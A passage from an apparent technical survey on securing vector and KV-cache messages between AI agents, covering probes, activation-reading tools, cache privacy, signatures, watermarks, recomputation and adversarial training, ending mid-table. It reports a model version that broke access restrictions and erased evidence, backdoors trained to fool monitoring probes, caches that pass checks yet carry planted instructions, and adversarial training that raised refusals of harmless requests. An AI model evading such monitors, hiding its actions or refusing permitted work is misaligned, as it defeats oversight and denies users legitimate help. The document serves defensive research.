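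With labelled examples, a linear probe detected 99% of triggered inputs without a false alarm. On GPT-2, this kind of probe still separated triggered from clean inputs perfectly after Parekh trained the backdoor to reduce the distance between the two groups by a factor of 16, and after Parekh trained it specifically to fool a probe. Parekh also proves that a working backdoor must leave a trace that a linear classifier can detect, but the theorem guarantees only that at least one triggered state can be separated from one clean state, which is much less than the experiments found.

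The perfect scores are less useful in practice than they look, because a defender who can label triggered inputs already knows the trigger and could search the prompts for it. An operator that receives vector messages could attack its own system and train a probe on the results. The probe would probably recognise the same attacks again, but Parekh's results don't show that it would catch new ones. Parekh's results also seem to conflict with those of Brito and Baquero, whose attacker easily got past a learned detector. The likely reason is that this attacker optimised against a detector that was already fixed, whereas Parekh's defender had labelled examples of each modified backdoor, which a real defender would rarely have in time.

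Detecting that something is wrong with a message is easier than reading what it says. On the logic test ProsQA, Parekh applied the model's output layer to each latent step separately, a technique called the logit lens. Each step pointed to the correct answer even though the model gave the wrong one. A probe, however, could tell from the first step alone whether the trigger was present. So a single vector can contain a detectable trace of an attack even when its apparent content is reassuring.

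A related defence forces the model to produce a word at randomly chosen latent steps. In its best setting, it flagged 32% of triggered inputs and 19.5% of clean ones. It never reduced the attack's success. In this case, a reader would have to interpret the steps together. Comparing the embedding table with a clean copy is simpler, but works only for a downloaded model, not for a message.

An operator can probe the target model after it receives the message instead of examining the message itself. Baser and colleagues used a direction in the target's hidden states that separates harmful from harmless requests. They scaled the scores so that the average harmful request in a calibration set scored 1 and the average harmless one scored 0. Harmful test requests averaged 0.71 or 0.72 when the targets read them directly, but the same requests averaged only 0.20 to 0.41 after a handoff from a de-aligned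 source.

An attacker can also make the target answer harmful requests even when the probe's reading for harm is high. In one experiment, Baser and colleagues added a learned correction to incoming caches, then fine-tuned the de-aligned source to get past it. The probe's reading was between 0.71 and 0.81, about the same as when the target reads the request directly. The target still answered 73.3% to 87.5% of the harmful requests, because the altered cache made it begin with a compliant phrase. A monitor that blocked everything with a high reading would have caught these requests, but one that relied on the target to refuse requests with a high reading would not.

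Baser and colleagues also point out that detectors of this kind assume the defended model computed its own hidden states, which is not true after a handoff. An operator would therefore have to train and test a probe on messages that had gone through the real handoff.

### Translating a vector into words

A probe tests a vector for one property that someone chose in advance. Translation tools are meant to be more open-ended. Most are language models that receive a vector in place of a word and write about it. They differ mainly in how researchers train them, since there are no known correct translations to train on.

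One solution is to use vectors whose origin is known. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes how Pan and colleagues, who created the LatentQA dataset in 2024, trained models to answer questions about hidden states, with the correct answers based on the text that had produced those states. For example, if one model is told to talk like a pirate, a second receives only the first model's hidden states and has to predict how the first will talk. The developer knows the right answer from the instruction.

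*Activation Oracles* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, extends this approach to a general-purpose tool. An activation oracle is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study. The user types a question, the software inserts the hidden states at reserved positions in the prompt, and the oracle answers in ordinary language. It learns from LatentQA's conversations, yes-or-no questions, and predicting the words before or after a stretch of hidden states. Training uses about a million examples, but only 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained each oracle on one model's hidden states, then used it on that model and its fine-tuned versions.

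An oracle's fluent answer can be misleading in several ways:

- **It may not come from the vector's deeper content.** *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from a hidden state and then answer from that text alone. With a tampered message, such an oracle might reconstruct the innocent original and miss the change.
- **It gives no sign of certainty.** *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a test of the Qwen3 oracles on safety tasks, in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.
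- **It may omit a concept that is present.** *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

Natural language autoencoders don't need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The verbaliser V turns a hidden state *h* into a short description, and the reconstructor R tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

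‖ *h* − R( V(*h*) ) ‖²

A good description should contain the information needed to rebuild the vector, but the formula doesn't require it to be true or even readable. Without preparation, a copy of the model writes nonsense as the verbaliser because it has never received a hidden state in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries of the text behind each hidden state. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from normal language. After full training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation between hidden states. An alteration in the remaining 20% to 40% might not affect the description at all.

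### How accurate the translations are

Anthropic already uses these autoencoders to audit its models before release. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the auditors to training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. In another case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview broke through access restrictions and then removed the evidence, which the descriptions interpreted as an attempt to avoid detection.

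The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring positions. According to *From Correlation to Cause*, the rate of false claims does not fall with further training. Auditors can tolerate these errors because they also have the conversation and can check their suspicions in other ways. Someone who receives a vector message without its text has much less to check the description against.

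Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran the newest tests, using Qwen3-8B, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. One test asked for facts about a text's author or origin that the model picks up but reports poorly, such as the author's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of a few hidden states than from the text itself. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model didn't report when asked directly.

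Another test came closer to what an operator most needs to know about a message, which is whether it would change the receiving model's behaviour. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When it got the last question wrong, a judge had to tell from the description whether the mark had caused the mistake. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training rounds, and none of the improved versions did much better. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about how a model would have behaved otherwise. They cite a study in which several such tools, including these autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

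To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training rounds in which a judge rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but the tool became less likely to report a concept that the researchers had artificially added to the hidden states. This matters for security because an attacker who adds a direction to a message makes much the same change. Using the judge's reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

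Describing every position in a long message takes too much computation. Averaging the hidden states over several positions reduces the computation but can hide a localised signal. In models trained to keep a secret word, the tool mentioned the word most often when applied to the start of the answer, and wider averages made it harder to find. Signs that the model had detected that it was inventing facts were spread over many positions, so averaging helped until the window became longer than the invented passage. Brito and Baquero's attacks changed only five positions per question, so a wide average might well hide them.

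### Using these tools on messages between agents

Most of these tests used hidden states from a single model that was reading or writing ordinary text. Messages between agents can also contain hidden states from latent steps, which match no text, so a tool trained on ordinary text may describe them badly. The tools' developers also rescale each vector before the tool reads it, which removes information about the vector's overall size. Multiplying a hidden state by 8 would therefore leave the description the same, although this kind of change to the cache reduced Brito and Baquero's system to zero correct answers.

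KV caches are harder to read because the tools take hidden states as input, not keys and values. In Qwen3-4B, a hidden state has 2,560 numbers, while the keys and values for one position at one layer have 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048, so one layer's cache entry generally doesn't determine the hidden state it was computed from. A mapped cache has no such hidden state in the target model. Developers could train a translator directly on keys and values, but they would have to show that it works for the particular model and mapper.

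Inspections of real messages have so far been much coarser. *HyLaT* (2026), which describes agents that exchange both text and vectors, plots the vectors from five datasets and finds that they cluster by subject. A reader could perhaps tell from the clusters that a message concerns medicine, but not its specific content. The paper also finds that an agent attends strongly to the other agent's vectors when it produces its own, but cautions that attention patterns don't establish cause and effect.

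Researchers can learn more by replacing a message and observing the result, as Cheng and colleagues did with cache swaps. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) uses such interventions to measure whether a message depends on what the sender saw and whether it changes the receiver's behaviour. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) replaces the sender's message but leaves the receiver's own context unchanged. It notes that recent audits treat the presence of a message, its specific content and the sender's identity as separate properties. These experiments can show that a message matters, but they don't translate it, and running them on every message would be slow.

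### Recovering private text from a cache

Translation is much easier when the goal is only to recover the text behind an ordinary cache. At the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token, apart from the rotation that marks its position. Anyone with a copy of the model can therefore compute the keys and values for the whole vocabulary and find the closest match at each position.

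Baser and colleagues showed that this lookup still works after a mapper has converted the cache. They created 500 synthetic private records, such as medical forms and bank disputes, each with ten fields. The attacker saw only the mapped cache and knew only which public model was the target. With the ridge mapper on Qwen, the lookup recovered 94.6% of the tokens, including every field of every record. It recovered between 94.5% and 100% for all the Qwen and Ministral mappers. For Llama, it recovered between 79.4% and 94.1%, with names and diagnoses intact but most long numbers garbled.

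A cache offers almost no secrecy, even though a person can't read it. Baser and colleagues argue that a useful mapper has to reproduce the target's first-layer entries, and that these entries identify the tokens. Leaving out the first layer doesn't keep the tokens secret, because probes trained on public text recovered 51% to 86% of them from deeper layers of mapped Qwen caches.

An honest receiver can use the same lookup to read a message. If the cache really comes from text, the lookup takes less compute than an autoencoder's description and is more exact. But it shows only the first layer, so an attacker can alter a deeper layer while the recovered text still looks harmless. To rule this out, the receiver would have to recompute the whole cache from that text, which takes a full prefill.

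### How LCGuard hides private input

Asif and colleagues developed LCGuard to prevent this kind of recovery. They assume an attacker knows the model family and can observe some or all of the caches that agents exchange, for example through logs or a compromised agent. The attacker trains a decoder to reconstruct an agent's private input from these caches. With LCGuard, the sending agent first passes its cache through a learned transformation that should keep the information needed for the task and remove the information the decoder uses.

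The transformation and the decoder train against each other. In one step, the decoder learns to reduce its reconstruction error L(rec). In the next, the decoder stays fixed and the transformation learns to minimise

L(task) − β · L(rec)

Here L(task) is the error on the agents' task, and β sets the weight on privacy relative to performance. The full version trains against a decoder that sees every message in the system, because an attacker might combine fragments from several messages. A simpler version protects each message separately.

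The table shows how three Qwen3-4B agents in a chain scored on AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks between agents. All scores range from 0 to 1.

| Method | Leakage | Attack success | Task accuracy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected cache | 0.750 | 0.880 | 0.640 | 0.760 |
| PrivAct (trains agents to respect privacy) | 0.449 | 0.790 | 0.531 | 0.431 |
| ADAPT (adds noise) | 0.190 | 0.413 | 0.330 | 0.270 |
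| LCGuard, each message separately | 0.238 | 0.291 | 0.582 | 0.630 |
| LCGuard, whole system | 0.181 | 0.259 | 0.629 | 0.700 |

LCGuard cut leakage by about three quarters with little loss of accuracy. Adding noise reduced leakage almost as much but destroyed much of the useful content. Attacks still succeeded at a high rate when the agents were trained to behave discreetly, because their caches contained the private information.

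The protection is partial, and its measured strength depends on the decoder. On another privacy benchmark, attack success rose from 0.285 with a small decoder to 0.365 with a larger one, so a stronger decoder might recover more. Raising β from 0 to 2 lowered attack success from 0.810 to 0.195, but it also lowered task accuracy from 0.750 to 0.610. For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the paper lists identical attack success and helpfulness on two different benchmarks, to three decimal places, which suggests a reporting error.

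### Privacy against auditability

An attacker trying to steal the content of a cache and an auditor trying to check it need much the same decoder. LCGuard's training penalises anything that helps such a decoder, so it could also make auditing harder. Asif and colleagues measure leakage and task performance, but these measurements don't show how much an auditor could still read. Existing probes and translators would at least need retraining, because LCGuard's transformation changes what a normal message looks like.

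The conflict may be limited, since LCGuard hides only the private input and tries to preserve what the task requires. An auditor checking whether a message contains an order to send money doesn't need the patient's name. However, Asif and colleagues count retrieved documents and agents' intermediate outputs as private input. A stranger's planted instruction would typically be in a retrieved document, so the transformation might hide it along with the rest of the document. The instruction could still influence the target if the transformation treated it as relevant to the task.

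The severity of this problem depends on who should not see the private input. If the threat is an outsider who intercepts messages, encryption protects the content in transit, and the receiver can still examine the full cache. If one operator runs all the agents, its auditors can inspect the text and the original cache before the transformation. LCGuard is most useful when the receiving agent should not learn the private input, for example because it belongs to another company. But then the receiver can't check the message against the original text without seeing what the sender wants to hide. A third party that both sides trust would have to check the original and confirm that the transformed message was made from it.

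## Proving where a message came from

An operator who can't read a vector message may still be able to establish who sent it and how it was made. Such evidence can support three separate claims: that nobody altered the message in transit, that it came from the named sender, and that its content is harmless. The first two claims can be true of a message that does serious damage. In Brito and Baquero's main attacks, for instance, the compromised specialist produced the harmful cache itself, so the cache arrived unaltered from its named sender.

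| Defence | Not altered on the way | From the named sender | Harmless content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest: a record of the message, sealed with a secret key | Yes | Yes, if the secret key is safe | No |
| Watermark: a hidden pattern in the numbers | Only partly, as tested | Mostly | No |
| Recomputation: rerunning the model on the text | Yes, within a numerical tolerance | No, but it shows which model and text produced the message | No |
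| Cryptographic proof of the computation | Only if the proof covers the message | No, but it shows which model ran | No |
| Hardware attestation: a chip certifies its software | Only together with a signature | It identifies the machine and its software | No |

### A signed manifest

Brito and Baquero protect each cache in four steps:

1. The specialist's software computes a hash of the finished cache with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any file into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one number in the cache changes the hash completely.
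2. The software writes a manifest, a short record that contains this hash, a hash of the specialist's readable commitment, the cache's format, and the identities of the specialist, the session and the model.
3. A function called HMAC combines the manifest with a secret key to produce a tag: tag = HMAC(secret key, manifest).
4. The coordinator, which also holds the secret key, recomputes the hash and the tag before it uses the cache. If either differs, it rejects the cache.

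The tag binds all the items in the manifest together. An attacker who swaps in a cache from another session, or pairs a cache with a different commitment, can't produce a matching tag without the secret key. But anyone who holds the secret key can make valid tags, so an operator needs a separate key for each sender to tell the senders apart.

In a replay of recorded messages, the check accepted all 774 honest messages and rejected all 295 tampered ones. The recordings contained only descriptions of the caches, not their full numbers, so the replay mainly tested the manifest's logic. In separate tests on real tensors, the software accepted the original and rejected it when a single value was changed, when it was multiplied by 8, when its sign was reversed, and when the session or secret key was wrong. A correct implementation should score perfectly on these tests because the check has no threshold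 to tune.

After a cache is rejected, the coordinator can leave the specialist out or use only its written commitment. With one rejected cache per question, leaving the specialist out gave an exact-match score of 33.8% on HiddenBench, about the same as without an attack, while using the commitment gave 18.5%. On 100 HotPotQA questions, leaving the specialist out gave 45.0% and using the commitment gave 46.0%, compared with 47.0% without an attack and 16.0% when a damaging cache got through. An attacker can still suppress one specialist's evidence, but does much less harm than when the cache is accepted.

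The manifest does not protect against a compromised specialist that tags its own harmful cache. Brito and Baquero state this limit and leave managing secret keys to others.

### Caches in storage

Caches can also change while they sit in memory or on disk. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) tests a simpler way to detect such changes in vLLM, using a hash without a secret key. The server hashes each block of a shared cache when the block is complete and again whenever a request reuses it. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it. The check caught all 120 injected bit flips and raised no false alarms over 3,000 requests.

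The check also caused no measurable slowdown, but the test handled one request at a time on a machine whose processor and GPU share memory. Ordinary servers would have to copy each block between the two, which takes longer. An attacker who can overwrite both the block and its stored hash could defeat the check. vLLM's maintainers declined the patch because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

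Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, go further and encrypt stored caches. Their system, VEILKV, ties each private cache to its owner, a single-use request number and the current version of the secret key. In their tests, it rejected all 493,640 altered caches and labels and refused reused request numbers, even after a restart. For Llama-3.1-8B and prompts of 32 to 767 tokens, protecting a cache took 103 to 555 milliseconds and recovering it took 37 to 494. Heo and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model processed 8,000 tokens in about 1.2 seconds, so a new prefill may well be faster than decryption for prompts as short as those tested with VEILKV.

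A server can also pick the wrong cache without any tampering. In *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied servers that run the same base model with different adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise it for a task. The shared store looked up caches by their text and the model's name but ignored the adapter, so servers answered from caches computed with a different adapter. Accuracy fell from 94% to 64%.

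The repair expands the label used for lookup to include the adapter, the precision and version of the weights, the cache's number format, and the group of users who may share the cache. This changed the delay by at most 0.34 milliseconds. The labels have to mean the same thing on every server, since two servers may number the same adapter differently. A signed manifest needs the same level of detail, because one that gives only the model's name can authenticate a cache that the wrong weights produced.

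### A watermark inside the cache

*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) puts evidence of where a message came from into the cache itself, as a faint pattern that a verifier can find only with a secret key. The system is meant for chains like LatentMAS, in which all agents run the same model.

Each agent has its own secret key. For every layer, this key selects 16 of the 128 numbers in each of the cache's key and value vectors. It also determines a sign σ, either +1 or −1, for each selected number at each position and in each head. The software then changes the number slightly:

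marked number = original number + α · σ

The strength α is 0.3 in every layer for the cache's keys. For the cache's values, it rises from 0.003 in the first layers to 0.15 in the last, where the original numbers are larger. Without the secret key, the signs look random and average out. A verifier who has the secret key multiplies each selected number by its sign, which turns the pattern into a constant +α, and then averages over the heads. A score measures how closely the result matches a constant, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. The verifier accepts any cache that scores above 0.01.

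Beheshti and Xu ran 500 GSM8K questions through four Qwen3-4B agents, which produced 1,500 handoffs. The verifier found the mark in all of them, with scores of at least 0.291. With wrong secret keys, the score never exceeded 0.0070, so there were no false positives. The mark didn't noticeably affect accuracy, which was 92.4% with it and 92.0% without.

These results show that the verifier can recognise a mark, but not that it can detect tampering. The paper also reports that 1,500 of 1,500 handoffs were "detected" under attack. This means that the verifier still found the mark in the altered caches, so under the paper's rule it would have accepted all of them.

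| Change to the marked cache | Average score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Compression to 8 bits per number | 0.296 | 93.0% |
| Attack direction added to keys and values, strength 1 | 0.306 | 86.8% |
| Attack direction added to keys and values, strength 2 | 0.302 | 1.4% |
| Noise added to values, strength 0.5 | 0.291 | 0.0% |
| Noise added to keys and values, strength 4 | 0.036 | 1.0% |

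The attack directions are averaged differences like those of Wang and colleagues. A higher threshold would catch the heaviest noise, but no single threshold would separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Compression to 8 bits did no harm, yet it lowered the average score more than the attack that cut accuracy to 1.4%. That attack's average score was also well within the normal variation of clean caches. These figures don't support the paper's description of the mark as fragile, meaning that any change strong enough to harm the answers would also disrupt the mark.

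The claim that KVMARK can locate altered layers also needs qualifying, because the test compared each altered cache with its own clean copy. When Beheshti and Xu added noise to the values in layers 19 to 35, the scores fell in all 17 of those layers and in none of the other 19, across 500 pairs. A receiver has only one cache, and a low score alone doesn't show that a layer was altered, because scores also differ between unaltered layers. The attack lowered layer 19's average score from 0.136 to 0.122, which was still higher than the untouched layer 18's 0.107. Anyone who had the clean copy could find the altered layers by comparing the cached values directly, without KVMARK.

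The system does better against replay, in which an attacker records a genuine marked cache and sends it again in answer to a different question. With fixed secret keys, the verifier accepted all 500 replayed caches, but it accepted only one of 500 when the secret key also depended on a hash of the question. An old cache should still pass if someone asks exactly the same question, because the secret key would be the same. A request number that is valid only once, as in VEILKV, prevents this.

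Marking a cache of 14 positions took about 224 milliseconds, and checking it took 154. Beheshti and Xu say that both times grow in proportion to length, so a cache of 1,400 positions would take about 22 seconds to mark and 15 to check. Most of this time comes from unoptimised code, so a better implementation could be much faster.

### Compromised senders

Beheshti and Xu list protection against compromised senders as an advantage over Brito and Baquero's manifest, but in their threat model they say that the system only partly addresses an agent that marks corrupted output with its own secret key. Such an agent has the key because it needs it to mark honest messages.

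The partial protection comes from checking for earlier agents' marks. Each agent in the chain adds entries to the cache and leaves the existing ones in place, so the planner's mark should still be there at the end. When a compromised agent in the tests discarded its input and wrote a new cache, the verifier found the planner's mark in at most 5 of 500 cases, and could detect the replacement from the mark's absence in the rest.

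KVMARK detects compromised agents that discard the entries they received. An agent that keeps those entries and adds harmful ones of its own would pass, according to a footnote in the paper. The check also can't detect a compromised first agent in a chain, because that agent has no earlier marks to preserve.

### Checking by recomputation

A receiver that has the text and the same model can also recompute the cache and compare it with the one it was sent. Qasim and colleagues got an exact match when they started from stored hidden states, but two untampered runs of a whole model often differ slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* may differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*). The order of additions depends on the GPU, the software and the other requests that the server is processing.

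*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen3 model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely token. A checker therefore has to tolerate small differences, so an attacker could make some small changes without being detected.

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, measured how much tolerance is necessary. They wanted customers to be able to check whether a company hired to run an open-weight model really uses that model. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest numbers in the last layer's hidden state and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The verifier reruns the model on the prompt and the answer, then compares its own numbers with the fingerprint, mainly by their exponents, which give each number's rough size.

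Honest runs on different GPUs and with different software differed in at most 28 of the 128 exponents. Runs with an altered system prompt differed in at least 67, and runs with a different model in at least 125. Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38 differences, which correctly separated all the honest runs from the dishonest ones. They expect smaller changes, such as minor prompt edits or slight fine-tuning, to be much harder to detect. For a 13-billion-parameter model, making the fingerprint added 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking it took 81 milliseconds.

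*INTELLECT-2* (2025), which used TOPLOC to train a model on untrusted computers, reports that checking answers is up to 100 times as fast as generating them. The verifier needs only a single prefill, but a cache handoff is meant to avoid that prefill, so checking every message would cancel the gain. Checking a random 5% of messages would keep most of the gain and eventually expose a sender that cheats regularly, but a single altered message would get through 95% of the time.

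The fingerprint also covers only the final hidden states. A sender could submit a genuine fingerprint with an altered cache, so the receiver would have to compare the cache itself and work out a new tolerance for it. An auditor who has the sender's full prompt may be able to repeat the latent steps, but the steps have to run one after another, and small differences could build up. For a mapped cache, the auditor has to rerun both the source model and the mapper. A match would show only that the mapper worked as built, and the mapper could still have a backdoor or weaken the target model's refusals.

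Karvonen and colleagues developed a more sensitive fingerprint, which compresses each hidden state with a random projection. It could detect from just two tokens that a provider had stored the model's weights in 4 bits, with an AUC above 0.999. They warn that any such fingerprint shows only that a text and its hidden states match. A dishonest provider could produce the text some other way and compute the fingerprint afterwards. This matters less for a cache made from a document, because the receiver mainly wants to know whether the cache matches the document.

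### Proofs and attested hardware

The receiver can't recompute the message if the sender keeps its weights or its text secret. In principle, the sender could attach a cryptographic proof that a particular model carried out the computation correctly, which the receiver could check without seeing the weights. Such proofs still take a lot of computing power and often cover only part of the computation.

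Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, produced a proof for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 1,259 seconds and verified it in 46.3 seconds. To save time, they divided the computation into 163 chunks and proved only 5. The first and last chunks are always included, which leaves three to cover the other 161, so a single false chunk among those would have about a 1.9% chance of being checked. The proof applied to a version of the model that uses whole numbers. In tests on the smaller TinyLlama, such a version chose the same next token as the original about 85% of the time.

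*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) works with the model's normal number format. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds of GPU time. By default, the system tolerates errors in just under half of the computation, because it is meant to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model. An attacker who alters a few cache entries would stay far below this limit. With a limit of 10%, a proof would take about 6.6 times as much computation, and a small change would still fall well below the limit.

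Hardware attestation takes less computation but requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. A protected part of the chip identifies the software being loaded and signs a statement about it with a built-in secret key. If only approved software can use the key that tags messages, an attacker who replaces that software cannot produce valid tags. This protects against some compromised senders that a manifest alone misses, but not against an attacker who exploits a flaw in the approved software while it runs. Song objects that the receiver must also trust the chip's firmware and its resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect evidence such as how long operations take. The method also works only on certain GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

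### An honest sender with a malicious page

None of these defences protects the receiver when an uncompromised subagent has read a web page with a planted instruction. The subagent's manifest is valid, its watermark is in place and its hardware runs the approved software. If the receiver reruns the subagent's model on the page, it gets the same cache. Baser and colleagues' test without a mapper showed that such a cache can make even a hardened model follow the planted instruction. The checks confirm that the cache accurately represents what the subagent read, including the attacker's instruction.

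## Repairing the message, hardening the receiver, or returning to text

A correctly signed message can still contain a planted instruction, so the receiving model has to behave safely whatever it receives. Developers can train the model to do this, or correct each message before the model uses it. If neither is reliable enough, they can replace part of the vector channel with text, which is slower.

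### Training against altered hidden states

Latent adversarial training hardens a model by attacking its hidden states while it learns. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, start from harmful requests that each come with a harmful answer and a refusal. The model reads a request and computes hidden states *h*. Training then repeats two steps:

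1. **Attack.** With the weights fixed, gradients find the disturbance δ, up to a maximum size, that minimises L( *h* + δ, harmful answer ).
2. **Defence.** With δ in place, training changes the weights to reduce L( *h* + δ, refusal ).

L falls as the model gives a higher probability to the answer in question. The disturbance affects only the prompt positions, in four layers spread evenly through the network. Ordinary conversations in the training data help keep the model useful.

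Hardening Llama-3-8B cut the success rate of an attack that forces the answer to begin compliantly from 48.8% to 6.8%, and that of GCG suffixes from 19.7% to 0.9%. Plain refusal training lowered these rates to 13.5% and 3.9%, so it accounts for much of the improvement. The hardened model lost 2.5 points on MMLU, and Sheshadri and colleagues could still find jailbreaks for it by hand. Their training method also perturbed the input embeddings, so the results aren't due to the hidden-state attacks alone.

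The newest comparison still uses fairly old models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods train against too few kinds of harmful behaviour. Their method trains up to 512 disturbances together to shift the model's deeper layers strongly and in different directions. The table gives the average score over seven text jailbreaks, from 0 (safest) to 100 (most harmful). One of the seven, CodeChameleon, disguises requests as programming tasks. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

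| Model | Training | Average jailbreak score | CodeChameleon score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 29.4 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Targeted latent training | 10.2 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chen and colleagues | 4.1 | 6.3 | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Targeted latent training | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Chen and colleagues | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% |
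| Mistral-7B | Original | 50.8 | 25.9 | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Targeted latent training | 12.7 | 22.8 | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Chen and colleagues | 5.3 | 8.9 | 4.2% |

Targeted training, the 2024 method, greatly reduced the average but hardly helped against requests disguised as code. It also roughly quadrupled refusals of harmless requests. The newer method did better on every measure in the table, but it also made all three models refuse more often.

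Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute such gaps to limited coverage in the training data. The attack step searches only near a fixed set of requests, and a request rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language may lie outside the area searched. They therefore use a second language model to generate many natural prompts that could lead to a given harmful answer, then train against disturbances around each one. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, this method had a slightly better average than targeted training on all three models, but its CodeChameleon scores were still between 19 and 21.

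Vector messages make the coverage problem worse because they can put a model into states far from those that any training request produces. In Mishra and colleagues' steering test, a Llama model with latent adversarial training resisted the text attack but not the steering. The training covers disturbances of limited size, so it may not cover larger ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all such methods, including theirs, explore only local directions around a model's own states.

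Hardening also assumes that the model will read the prompt itself, which is no longer true after a handoff. When Baser and colleagues had a model hardened against prompt injection answer from an unhardened model's cache, the hardening gave little protection. Latent adversarial training might protect a model better after a handoff, since it teaches the model to recover from disturbed states, but the three studies above tested robustness mainly with text attacks.

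Xu and colleagues hardened a robot's image encoder in a similar way, without retraining the language model. Protection varied with the task. Under the optimised patch, the robot failed on 39.4% of tasks that tested spatial relations and 91.2% of long tasks.

### Two partial repairs for mapped caches

An operator can correct the cache the target model receives without changing the model. Baser and colleagues tested three such defences, mainly against a de-aligned source, which was the only attack that had worked in all their settings.

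The first, mapper alignment, changes the calibration text. Baser and colleagues refitted the ridge mapper from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-32B on web text plus 500 harmful requests, each followed by a refusal. With a de-aligned source, the rate of harmful answers fell from 51.6% to about 32%. The rate was 20.5% when the target read the requests itself, so the refit removed about 60% of the increase. It barely affected prediction quality on web text. The calibration and test requests came from the same two benchmarks, so the repair might work less well on other kinds of request. Calibration is also limited because the mapper translates the source's cache, which already contains a de-aligned source's decision to comply.

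VReparo, the repair by Lin and colleagues mentioned earlier, acts after the mapper. For every layer and head, it learns a linear correction that moves the cached values towards those the target would have computed, and leaves the keys unchanged. A separate rule limits the correction's strength so that the target doesn't start refusing harmless requests.

The correction removed much of the damage that honest handoffs cause. With the ridge mapper on Qwen, the success rate of a role-play template fell from 54.7% to 27.7%, close to the 26.4% for the target alone. But a de-aligned source still got harmful answers to 26.7% to 56.2% of requests on Qwen, compared with 18.8% for the target alone. An attacker who optimised text through the correction succeeded 36% of the time on Qwen and 31% to 54% on Llama. The same text worked on at most 18% of requests when the target read it directly.

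VReparo also had side effects, such as lowering accuracy on GSM8K from 42.8% to 5.6% in one Llama setting. The rule that sets its strength left six of eight backdoored Llama mappers uncorrected, probably because those mappers look safe until someone uses the trigger. Both repairs use training data that contain no attacker, which Baser and colleagues see as the repairs' common weakness.

### HandoffGuard

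HandoffGuard, Baser and colleagues' own defence, is a small network that adds a correction to the keys and values of nearly every token in the mapped cache. Like LCGuard, it is trained against an adversary, but it works at the receiving end and is meant to produce safe behaviour rather than protect privacy.

The training goal is for the target to reply as if it had read the prompt itself. For each prompt *x*, the target first writes its normal reply. The guard G then learns to minimise

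Σ KL( P(*t* | *x*) ‖ P(*t* | G(M(S(*x*)))) )

P(*t* | …) is the target's predictions for token *t* of that reply, given the tokens before it. The first set of predictions comes from reading the prompt directly, and the second comes from the source S, the mapper M and the guard. KL measures how far the second set departs from the first, and the sum covers the first 32 tokens. Since the goal is the normal reply and not a refusal, the guard should not change answers to harmless requests.

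In the p1 variant, the source alternates between the normal model and a de-aligned copy. The p2 variant also uses gradients to perturb the source's input embeddings in half of the steps, pushing the target towards a harmful answer, as in latent adversarial training. Both were trained on 1,000 prompts, 400 of them harmful, using only the ridge mapper fitted on web text.

The table shows HarmBench success rates with the de-aligned source used in training, followed by refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The mappers were newly fitted, so the rates without a guard differ from those given earlier.

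| Target | Target alone | No guard | p1 | p2 | Harmless refused: alone | With p1 | With p2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
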